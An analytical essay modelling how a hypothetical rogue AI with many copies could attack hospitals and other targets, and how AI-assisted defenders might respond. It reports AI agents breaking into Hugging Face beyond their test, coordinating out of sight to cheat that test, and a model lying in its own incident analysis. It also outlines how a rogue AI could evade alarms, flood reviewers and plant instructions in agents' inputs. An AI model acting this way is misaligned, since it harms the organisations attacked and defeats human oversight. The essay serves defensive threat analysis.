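Barnes calls the third column the false-positive rate. GPT-5.2's 82.5% means that it took at least one wrong action in 33 of 40 break-ins, not that 82.5% of its actions were wrong. All four models took more than two correct actions for each wrong one, and they identified the real threat whenever they acted.

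Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful mainly because it acted less often. When it did act, it made at least one mistake in 72% of break-ins. The attacker had also planted instructions in the material the agents read, and the most effective kind influenced the agents' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. A rogue AI could use such instructions to make defenders disconnect their own servers.

These are small tests of models from 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint. The results support letting agents act alone only where mistakes do little harm. If wrongly disconnecting a reception computer does a hospital 1 unit of harm and leaving an intruder on it does 50, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. For a server that intensive care depends on, a wrong disconnection might do 100 units of harm. If an intruder would still do 50, the chance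 would have to exceed 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%, and a person should probably decide if there is time.

### The rogue AI's own errors

A rogue AI doesn't need anyone's approval, so all 55,000 of its copies can act at once. But their mistakes can expose it. If each copy takes two risky actions a day and one in 1,000 of those actions alerts a defender, the rogue AI triggers about 110 alerts a day. To reduce that number, it could slow down or assign two copies to check each one that acts, which would leave about 18,000 acting.

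That is still more than three times the defenders' 5,000 usable workers. The rogue AI spends some of its compute on checking, but it can check more work as it gains chips, while the defenders' capacity to check depends on people. If sampling or risk classes raised the defenders' cap to 50,000, their usable workers would outnumber the rogue AI's acting copies by less than three to one, even though the defenders have a hundred times as many chips.

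The rogue AI could also lengthen the defenders' queue. If 5,000 of its copies each sent two plausible flaw reports a day under false names, they would use up all 10,000 checks the reviewers can do in a day. Banning the senders would do little good, as curl found, because they could open new accounts. Requiring proof would stop the invented reports, but the rogue AI could report real but minor flaws instead and keep the serious ones for itself.

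## Whether enough workers can cover every point of attack

Even if people could review everything the defenders' AI workers produced, the defenders would still have to protect every point where an attacker could get in, while the attacker would need to get through at only one. Security researchers call this the defender's dilemma. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists it among the structural advantages that attackers have historically had.

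### What each point demands

If a system has n points of attack and each one holds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that every point holds = pⁿ

If a system has 100 points of attack and each holds with probability 0.99, all of them hold only 37% of the time. If each holds with probability 0.999, all of them hold 90% of the time. For a hospital with 2,000 computers to reach 90%, each computer could have only about a one in 19,000 chance of failing. In general, keeping the same overall chance with ten times as many points requires each point to be about ten times less likely to fail.

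Repeated checking can meet this standard with surprisingly little compute, provided the checks miss different weaknesses. Suppose each of 100 points starts with one weakness, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and fixing it. In the last column of the table, each weakness also has a 1 in 200 chance of being a kind that every copy of the model overlooks.

| Checks per point | Chance all 100 hold, independent mistakes | Chance all 100 hold, some shared blind spots |
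|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 37% | 22% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 61% |

If copies make mistakes independently, the defenders can easily cover every point with their spare copies. Even with 2,000 points, only five checks on each would give a 98% chance that all of them hold. If copies share blind spots, adding more copies can't raise the chance of holding all 100 points above 61%, and with 2,000 points at least one would almost certainly fail. Copies of the same model do seem to share some blind spots, which is another reason to vary the models or methods.

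The 37% figure also assumes that points fail independently. If 100 computers run the same program and one flaw would open all of them, they hold or fail together. The chance that all hold is then 99%, but in the other 1% of cases the attacker can get into all 100.

Defenders can also remove points of attack instead of guarding them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) describes a proposal to delete nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for decades-old hardware from the kernel, the core of Linux. AI tools kept finding defects in that code, and maintainers had to deal with them whether or not anyone still used the hardware. If each point has a 99% chance of holding, cutting the number of points from 100 to 50 raises the chance that all of them hold from 37% to 61%.

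### The intruder's dilemma

An intruder inside a watched network has to avoid every alarm, because the defenders need only one to work. If each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that the defenders act on, the intruder has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps unnoticed.

If each of 100 entry points has a 0.99 chance of holding, a rogue AI that tries them all gets in 63% of the time, and gets in and finishes unnoticed 23% of the time. Making each entry point ten times less likely to fail would cut the 23% to 3.4%. Raising the chance of an alarm at each step from 5% to 20% would instead cut it to 0.7%. But an intruder with an administrator's password might need only four steps, and with a 5% chance of an alarm at each, it would complete them unnoticed 81% of the time. It might also know which actions don't trigger alarms. And if alarms sound four times as often, most of them may be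 false.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, worked out the intruder's dilemma for phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving an attacker access. If an attacker sends N messages to one organisation,

chance of an undetected break-in = [1 − (1 − chance of a click)ᴺ] × (1 − chance of a report)ᴺ

The chances apply to each message, and either a person or a filter can report it. The formula assumes that one report lets defenders find all the other messages.

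If each message has a 3% chance of being clicked and about a 2.5% chance of being reported, the attacker does best by sending 26, which gives a 28% chance of success. At 100 messages the chance falls to about 8%, because somebody almost certainly reports one. If AI wrote messages that fooled people 30% of the time, sending nine would succeed 84% of the time. A filter that caught a quarter of these messages would lower that to 28%.

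A rogue AI with 55,000 copies therefore can't use its numbers to overwhelm one hospital with messages. But if each copy wrote one message, the AI could send nine to each of about 6,100 hospitals.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Defenders can fix a thousand flaws without stopping an attack if the flaw the rogue AI holds isn't among them. Let c be the chance that the defenders find, and fix, any given flaw that the attacker holds. An attacker with k flaws then keeps at least one with probability

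1 − cᵏ

If c is 0.9, an attacker with one flaw has a 10% chance of keeping it, but an attacker with ten has a 65% chance of keeping at least one. To cut that chance to 10%, the defenders would need a c of about 0.99. Finding more flaws helps the defenders only by raising c.

Before AI models could search for flaws, measured collision rates were far below 0.9. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held, and estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. At these rates, an attacker with one flaw would have an 80% to 94% chance of keeping it for a year, and an attacker with ten would almost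 certainly keep at least one.

RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep for use, while *Taking Stock* covered flaws in popular software, where many outsiders were looking for flaws and reporting them. The lower figure may be the better guide to a careful attacker's stockpile. It fits Eric Rescorla's argument, recounted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that defenders' searches barely weaken attackers because attackers rarely hold the flaws defenders find.

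AI seems to have made collisions more common in some places. According to Kundu in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*, Torvalds complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" in reports to the Linux security list, caused by different people finding the same bugs with the same AI tools.

The best-known collision of the year involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Calif, a security firm working with OpenAI, began auditing it on 30 July and found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Meanwhile, a researcher at another firm, Wiz, had asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress could also be used against a rival program for running websites. After eight hours, the agent reported that the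 attack had failed but that it had found a problem in PHP itself, according to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

Press accounts differ on how closely the teams' findings overlapped. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and Wiz found the flaws independently after Calif. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with an additional flaw, and UA.News describes related flaws whose common source the two firms then looked for together. Finding a shared cause can protect against flaws beyond those either team reported, but two days after the patch came out, PHP's maintainers announced a related flaw that affected fully patched versions.

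A single case can't give a collision rate, because people hear about flaws that two teams found but not about those that only an attacker found. The Windows test by Kim, Lee and colleagues gives a better estimate. Its seven models found about a quarter of the flaws that Microsoft fixed, which puts c at about 0.25, higher than in either 2017 study but far below 0.9. Defenders with millions of copies should find a larger share, especially if they have the same model as the rogue AI.

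### When more effort starts to help the defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how this overlap changes as both sides search harder. Their software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender D, each at random. The attacker ends up with

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

and neither A nor D can exceed N. The table applies this to software with 10,000 flaws when the defenders always find a hundred times as many as the rogue AI.

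| Defenders find | Rogue AI finds | Zero-days it keeps, on average | Chance it keeps at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 9,000 | 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 63% |
| 9,990 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

More searching by both sides helps the rogue AI until the defenders have found half the flaws, because most of the flaws it finds are new to them. After that, more searching helps the defenders, because fewer flaws remain that they haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call these phases gap exploitation and defensive saturation. They compare this to land warfare, where a wall along half a border is worth much less than a wall of half the height along the whole border, because attackers can go around it. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not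 extend to the Belgian border, a gap Germany exploited in 1940.

For a rogue AI that needs only one flaw, the last column matters most, and there the defenders' lead achieves almost nothing until they have found about 99% of the flaws. Whether they can get that far depends on the model's assumptions, which are that no new flaws appear, that the two sides have no tendency to find the same ones, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that relaxing the assumptions about overlap and constant returns does not change the basic pattern, and that greater overlap favours the defender. But diminishing returns could make the last 1% of flaws extremely hard to find. If each further flaw takes exponentially more work, as in fuzzing, even 5.5 million copies might get the defenders no further than the middle of the table.

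Lohn and Jackson built diminishing returns into their model of discovery:

flaws found per week = C ÷ t^α

Here t is the number of weeks since the search began, C is the initial rate, and α (alpha) measures how quickly that rate falls. The total approaches a ceiling if α is above 1 and grows without limit if it is below 1. Earlier studies had put α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for people in bug bounty schemes.

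With Lohn and Jackson's values for C and the fuzzer's α set at 3, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in a program, nearly all of them in the first three months. The people find about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years, and at the end they are still finding one every two weeks. So when the fuzzer stops finding flaws, the program may still contain others that people can find.

Lohn and Jackson concede that the actual number of flaws must be finite, but warn that an AI as inventive as the people in bug bounty programs could keep finding new ones for years, for attackers to exploit and defenders to manage. For checking a program before release, they prefer a fast search to an inventive one, since the aim is to leave little for others to find. Their model can't be used to determine which side gains, because it represents one searcher at a time and omits how often two searchers find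 the same flaw.

Their other model covers what happens after somebody discloses a flaw that has no patch yet:

share of machines an attacker can exploit = share without the patch × chance that an exploit exists

In data from before AI could write patches or exploits, the share of machines exposed to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. AI workers can write both faster, but this helps the attacker more because most of the defenders' delay comes from installing patches. If patches and exploits could be written instantly, half the machines would still be exposed on day 100. If installation were also five times as fast, only about 3% would be.

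### Whether flaws are running out

The large AI-assisted searches of 2026 show that software contained a great many old flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports 423 security bugs fixed in an April release of Firefox and 1,072 bugs fixed in Chrome in June. These totals could mean that software makers are clearing the backlog, or that far more flaws remain to be found.

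Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many flaws there are. If one search finds 1,000 flaws and another finds 200, of which 180 were in the first 1,000, the first search probably found about 90% of them, which puts the total at about 1,100. If only 20 were in the first 1,000, the total is probably about 10,000. This method tends to underestimate the total because both searches find the easy flaws. The quarter found in the Windows test suggests that flaws in that code are far from exhausted.

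The most hopeful sign from Linux is weaker than it sounds. On 8 November, Torvalds passed on Alexei Starovoitov's claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports in BPF, the part of the kernel where Starovoitov leads work. Torvalds wrote that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", though he thought most other areas were not there yet, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that he gave no counts. Fixes can also outpace reports when maintainers clear a backlog faster, even if searchers are finding as many flaws as before.

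Linux Stans points out that developers had used AI to review changes to BPF for some time. Bugs caught in review never become reports, which may be why BPF's bug reports began to fall first. Other projects could adopt the same practice.

Meanwhile, new code keeps arriving. In *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements* (Larabel, 2026), Torvalds says that Linux 7.4 took in almost 20,000 changes during the two weeks when developers add new work, compared with the usual 15,000 or so, and he attributes much of the increase to AI. On 24 November he objected to a late update of 41,197 lines, mostly tests, that also contained many AI-generated fixes. Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) paraphrases his argument that both people and AI still add bugs when they fix things. A bug that stayed hidden for years is subtle, so its fix touches subtle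 code and may also be wrong.

If new flaws never stop arriving, the number present at any time settles at

flaws present = new flaws per month × average months before someone fixes them

If a program gains 100 flaws a month and each lasts six months, it contains 600. If AI workers found and fixed flaws ten times as fast, it would contain 60. Extra workers can therefore greatly reduce the number of flaws, but they would have to catch flaws before release to bring it close to zero.

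Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, expects makers to do this. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he says AI tools will, after a chaotic period, clear out old software and make way for new software that is more secure from the start. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* describes past searches as sparse samples of a huge attack surface. It predicts that dense AI searches will eventually favour defence, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 while patches roll out slowly. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on Schneier on Security, includes among its unknowns how abundant flaws are and whether AI will find the subtler ones. That caution seems right, because there is much better evidence so far that easy flaws are running low in well-searched programs than that flaws will run out altogether.

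### The cost of covering everything

A different objection, from Withers, is that defenders may not be able to afford dense searching. Most automated security tools used to need little computing power, so defenders could run them everywhere. The most capable AI models cost much more to run, especially when they work on a problem for longer. If this trend continues, defenders might not be able to afford the best models across their whole attack surface, while an attacker could still afford to use them on a small part of it.

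The defenders' compute lead in the running example doesn't remove this problem. If the defenders spread 5.5 million copies over 10,000 programs, each program gets 550. If the rogue AI puts its 55,000 copies on ten of those programs, each gets 5,500. The rogue AI then has ten times as many workers as the defenders on each program it searches, though it has a hundredth as many in total. The defenders at least match it on each program only if it spreads its copies evenly over 100 or more programs.

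The disadvantage in flaws found would be less than tenfold, because later copies mostly find the same flaws as earlier ones. Defenders also know which programs matter most and can search those harder, and they can share the cost. GPT-6 Sol's search of one Windows component cost about $360 in tokens, so searching a million components of that size would cost $360 million, plus more whenever the code changed. No hospital could pay that, but large software makers could pay it together, and one fix would serve every customer.

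Withers' objection is therefore strongest for whatever is unique to one organisation. A hospital's network settings, user permissions and in-house programs are part of its attack surface, and no other organisation's search for vulnerabilities will cover them. Falling inference prices should help the hospital, but they also help the attacker.

### Organisations that lag behind

Shared fixes also don't protect organisations that haven't installed them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls such organisations "trailing-edge". They run old software, have few security staff and may have been safe mainly because they weren't worth an attacker's time. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these organisations become worth attacking. Lohn and Jackson similarly expect little-known organisations to receive phishing messages as carefully written as those now sent to important targets.

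Suppose a rogue AI attacks 5,000 hospitals once each. An attack has a one in 1,000 chance of success at the 4,500 hospitals with stronger security and a one in ten chance at the other 500. On average, the AI breaks into 4.5 of the stronger hospitals and 50 of the weaker ones. Making the stronger hospitals ten times safer would prevent about four break-ins, while making the weaker ones only twice as safe would prevent 25.

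How much this matters depends on what the rogue AI is trying to do. If it is looking for computers to run on or money to steal, almost any hospital will do, so its success depends on how well the weakest ones are defended. If it needs to get into a particular power company, a badly defended hospital helps only if it offers a way in, such as through a shared supplier.

PHP versions 8.1 and older will not receive official fixes for the flaws, so websites that still use them have to upgrade or stay exposed. But Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking known attacks about nine hours before the public announcement, even for non-paying customers. Defenders with plenty of compute could use such filters to protect organisations that are slow to fix their own systems. However, the filters block only the attacks they recognise, and only on sites that use the service.

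### People, passwords and suppliers

No search of a program's code will find an employee who can be fooled, a stolen password or a careless supplier. These points of attack may never reach the saturation on which Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result depends. Their model of missile defence, in which some missiles always get through, may be a better comparison:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

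The attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor stops its target, and Q is the chance that a missile which gets through hits. If P is 90% and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 1% of the missiles get through. One gets through if the attacker fires 100, and ten get through if it fires 1,000, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors.

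Lohn and Jackson assume that one report exposes a whole phishing campaign, which would make phishing easier to defend against than missiles. A rogue AI could avoid that by writing every message separately and sending each from a different account. If the messages differ enough, stopping one doesn't help to stop the rest, as with missiles. Two AI checks on every message might stop 99% of them, but a rogue AI that sent ten times as many would still get ten times as many through.

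The original arithmetic still applies to suppliers. If a hospital has 30 suppliers with access to its network, and each has a 98% chance of keeping its login safe, the chance that all 30 do is only 55%. The hospital's AI workers can't search the suppliers' networks, but they can check what each login can reach and restrict it to the one system the supplier needs. An intruder who steals a restricted login has to take more steps to reach anything else, and each step may set off an alarm.

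## Whether attack or defence splits better across many copies

A rogue AI gains little by putting more copies on a single break-in, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speedup for an intruder as much as for an investigator. The rogue AI gains far more by running many break-ins at once, because an attack on one hospital doesn't have to wait for an attack on another. Defenders can also divide their work by hospital, but they still face the defender's dilemma: they have to protect every hospital, because the rogue AI may need to breach only one.

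### A hundred attempts at once

If a rogue AI makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, a single attempt almost always fails, but a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. With 55,000 copies, the rogue AI in the running example could make all 300 attempts at once.

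Defenders can lower the chance that an attack on a hospital succeeds, but if they cut it to a tenth, the rogue AI could cancel the improvement by attacking ten times as many hospitals.

The formula exaggerates the value of numbers when attempts fail for the same reason. The hospitals may all have installed the same patch, or the copies may all lack the same skill. In every row of this table, the average chance of success per attempt is 1%:

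| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | almost 100% |
| 50% chance that none can work, otherwise 2% each | 43% | 50% |
| 90% chance that none can work, otherwise 10% each | 10% | 10% |
| All succeed or all fail | 1% | 1% |

If an obstacle stops every copy of the rogue AI, running more copies won't help. The AI would have to vary its methods, as defenders do when they search for flaws with several models.

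Attempts can also give each other away. Suppose the rogue AI attacks hospitals one after another, and each attempt has a chance d of raising an alarm that lets all the remaining hospitals block it. If an attempt either succeeds, raises the alarm or fails quietly, then

chance of a success before the alarm = p ÷ (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)ⁿ]

With p at 0.01 and d at 0.05, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 17% after a hundred attempts and barely rises after that. But if the rogue AI attacks all hundred hospitals within a few minutes, the warning arrives too late to help any of them, and the chance goes back to 63%. Being able to attack many targets at once may be the most useful thing an attacker gains from having many copies. Defenders can counter it only if hospitals share warnings and act on them before the attacks finish.

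Running many copies helps the rogue AI less if it needs to get into one particular power company. All its attempts then face the same defences and security staff, so they are more likely to fail together and to set off alarms.

### What a bigger budget buys each side

The formula also applies to defenders when one success is enough, for example when any of several copies could notice an intruder. But somebody has to recognise the success, which is usually easier for an attacker than for an investigator, so extra work should help attackers more.

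Kassianik and colleagues compared attack and defence directly. For attack, they used 39 challenges from hacking competitions, in which an agent has to break into or decode something to obtain a hidden piece of text. For defence, they had agents search a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated incidents there. They ran each task three times and limited how much the agent could spend on it.

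DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the attack challenges for $0.80 or less per attempt and 86.4% for up to $2.10. On investigation, doubling the model's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money gives an attacking agent more chances to recover from false starts, while an investigating agent often spends it on further searches after missing the relevant record.

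The $0.80 results come from the same runs as the $2.10 results. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if it had cost more than $0.80. They did this for other models too:

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Investigation, $0.80 | Investigation, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
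| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation than on attack, while Opus and DeepSeek gained more on attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus each improved most on the job where they had the most room to improve, so their results are weak evidence about the jobs themselves. DeepSeek provides the only clean comparison because it alone began with similar scores on both.

The 0.9-point gain when DeepSeek's limit on investigations doubled doesn't show that twice as much investigation would have been useless, because the agent evidently didn't use the extra allowance. Its total spending fell slightly, from $43.50 to $39.29, and more of its runs ended because they reached a separate limit of 250 messages. The gain is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

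The investigation questions are also an imperfect test of detective work. Opus earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 almost 55% without access to the logs, perhaps because the questions have been public since 2017 and their training data included the answers. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also received the answers to earlier questions, which real investigators would have to work out themselves.

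Kassianik and colleagues varied how much compute each attempt could use, not how many copies worked on a problem. Their results only weakly support the idea that attackers can use extra compute more easily than defenders, and they don't show whether a hundred investigators would do better than one.

### What a hundredth of the compute can still do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence on the attacking side. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens spent on an attempt adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

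AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so at that rate, a side that used a hundred times as many tokens on every attempt would have a success rate about 36 percentage points higher, which is a large advantage but far less than a hundredfold one.

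The returns look better when measured by the difficulty of the work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability from about two hours to about 14, measured by how long an expert would take. Task length therefore grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

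Long attacks also seem to require a minimum number of tokens per attempt. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. A single attempt with 100 million tokens might succeed, while a hundred attempts with 1 million tokens each would probably all run out before finishing.

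In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. It was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

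A rogue AI with a hundredth of the defenders' compute can still use as many tokens as each attempt needs if it makes fewer attempts. At the slower setting, its 55,000 copies write about 170 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 1,700 attempts of 100 million tokens. Even if long contexts cut its output fortyfold, it could make more than 40 a day. The defenders' lead in compute therefore limits how many networks the rogue AI can attack at once, but doesn't prevent it from attempting a long and difficult attack.

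However, each attempt would take almost five days if the copy wrote 36 tokens a second and 15% of the 100 million tokens were newly written, with the rest coming from rereading earlier material. Watchful defenders would therefore have a long time to notice the attempt.

AISI's networks were small, and nobody monitored them. The models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI says its results therefore can't establish whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The 97% figure applies only where an intruder can keep trying without anyone responding.

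Defenders can also run these attacks on their own systems. AISI did this and found a five-step path by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. A defender who searches this way gets most of the attacker's advantages, since one success is enough and it's easy to check whether a path works, and the defender doesn't have to avoid alarms. A hospital could run thousands of such attempts on a copy of its network, though it would then have to fix the flaws it found.

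### Defending without switching anything off

Having attackers and defenders compete directly avoids some problems of comparing separate tests. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. The teams had identical machines, and each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

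| Result | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success. When they also had to keep services running, their success rate fell below the attackers', though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Many defending agents had broken something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. A hospital couldn't accept a repair that shut down its patient records, so the defenders' lower success rate is more realistic.

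Balassone and colleagues take this near-parity as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. With only 46 teams, though, the results are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The conditions were also unusual, because defenders started with full control of their machines while attackers had only an address, and 15 minutes is very little time for an attack with several stages. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for the company that makes the software the agents ran on, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of that kind.

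Attack and defence could be nearly equal on one machine and still be unequal across many. If an attacker had a 28.3% chance of getting into each of ten machines, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

On the other hand, it looks like extra copies could reduce the defenders' main weakness. Each team had a single defending agent. A second could have tested every service after each change and reversed any change that broke something. A broken service is easy to recognise, unlike a wrong theory about what an intruder did.

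### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been running the agents in a test of hacking ability. The break-in is the only recorded contest with a large number of AI workers on one side.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. More than 50 found the board within hours of its creation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. METR examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent.

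Teams in the controlled experiments had at most about nine agents, and larger teams often did worse. The intrusion shows that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack without anyone organising them, but not that they did so efficiently. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The failures did little to hold the agents back, because enough of the other actions moved them forward. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let an attacker test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders far more evidence to interpret.

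All those failures should have made the agents easier to catch. If each action had even a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acted on, the defenders would have responded after 1,000 actions on average. Either the alarms were much less sensitive than that, or people didn't respond to them quickly enough.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests that the weakness was at least partly in the response. The company's AI monitoring flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, but the agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always reached someone in time. More AI monitors wouldn't have fixed this if nobody was on call to receive their warnings.

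OpenAI was no quicker. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were involved only after that announcement. OpenAI had far more compute than Hugging Face, but some of it was running the attackers.

AI workers were much more useful once the investigation began. Hugging Face had them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible because copies can read different parts of a log at the same time.

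Refusals, rather than headcount, delayed the start of the work. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the job because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attack attempts and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may also have changed between the two sets of runs. A rogue AI's copies don't need a provider's permission, so defenders who rent their AI workers should arrange access before they need it.

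The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal data sets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and data that its users download. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on their test, not trying to cause harm, and a Hugging Face employee said that every destructive command they sent to its cloud systems was a simulation. An equally large group that wanted to cause harm could have done much more damage in the same weekend.

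OpenAI also invited a three-person team from METR to investigate. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because reading everything by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The team found AI agents unreliable at this work. They didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

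## Lanchester's laws and when numbers compound

The Hugging Face intrusion happened once, so it can't show how adding workers to one side changes the outcome of a contest. Military analysts have equations for this. During the First World War, the British engineer F. W. Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov each worked out how two forces wear each other down (Slavík and Švígler, *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, 2026). Depending on how the fighting works, a side with 100 times as many fighters can be 100 or 10,000 times as strong.

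### The square law

Suppose every fighter can attack any opponent. Let D be the number of workers the defenders have and A the number the rogue AI has. Let d and a be the number of opponents that one worker on each side puts out of action per hour. Then

defenders' losses per hour = a × A

rogue AI's losses per hour = d × D

A larger force gains twice, because it removes opponents faster and so leaves fewer of them to strike back. To see how much that is worth, look at the squares of the two numbers. The square of a number changes at twice the number times its own rate of change. So d × D² falls by 2 × d × D × a × A per hour, and a × A² falls by the same amount. The difference between them,

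d × D² − a × A²

therefore never changes during the fight. If it is positive at the start, the rogue AI runs out of workers first. A side's strength is the effectiveness of each worker times the square of the number of workers.

When R is 100, the square of the defenders' numbers is 10,000 times the square of the rogue AI's, so each of the rogue AI's workers would have to be 10,000 times as effective for the two sides to be evenly matched. If the workers were equally effective, the defenders' 5.5 million copies would eliminate all 55,000 of the rogue AI's and lose about 275.

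A larger force loses much of this advantage if it fights in separate groups. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force that outnumbers its enemy two to one, while each enemy fighter is three times as effective. The larger force wins, because two squared is more than three. But if the enemy can fight the two halves one after the other, the enemy wins with 58% of its fighters left. In general, splitting a force into N equal groups that fight in turn divides its strength by N.

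Defenders have to split up to protect many places. Suppose they outnumber a rogue AI a hundred to one, but spread their copies evenly over 10,000 organisations. If the rogue AI attacked the organisations one at a time with all 55,000 of its copies, it would be an even match for the defenders.

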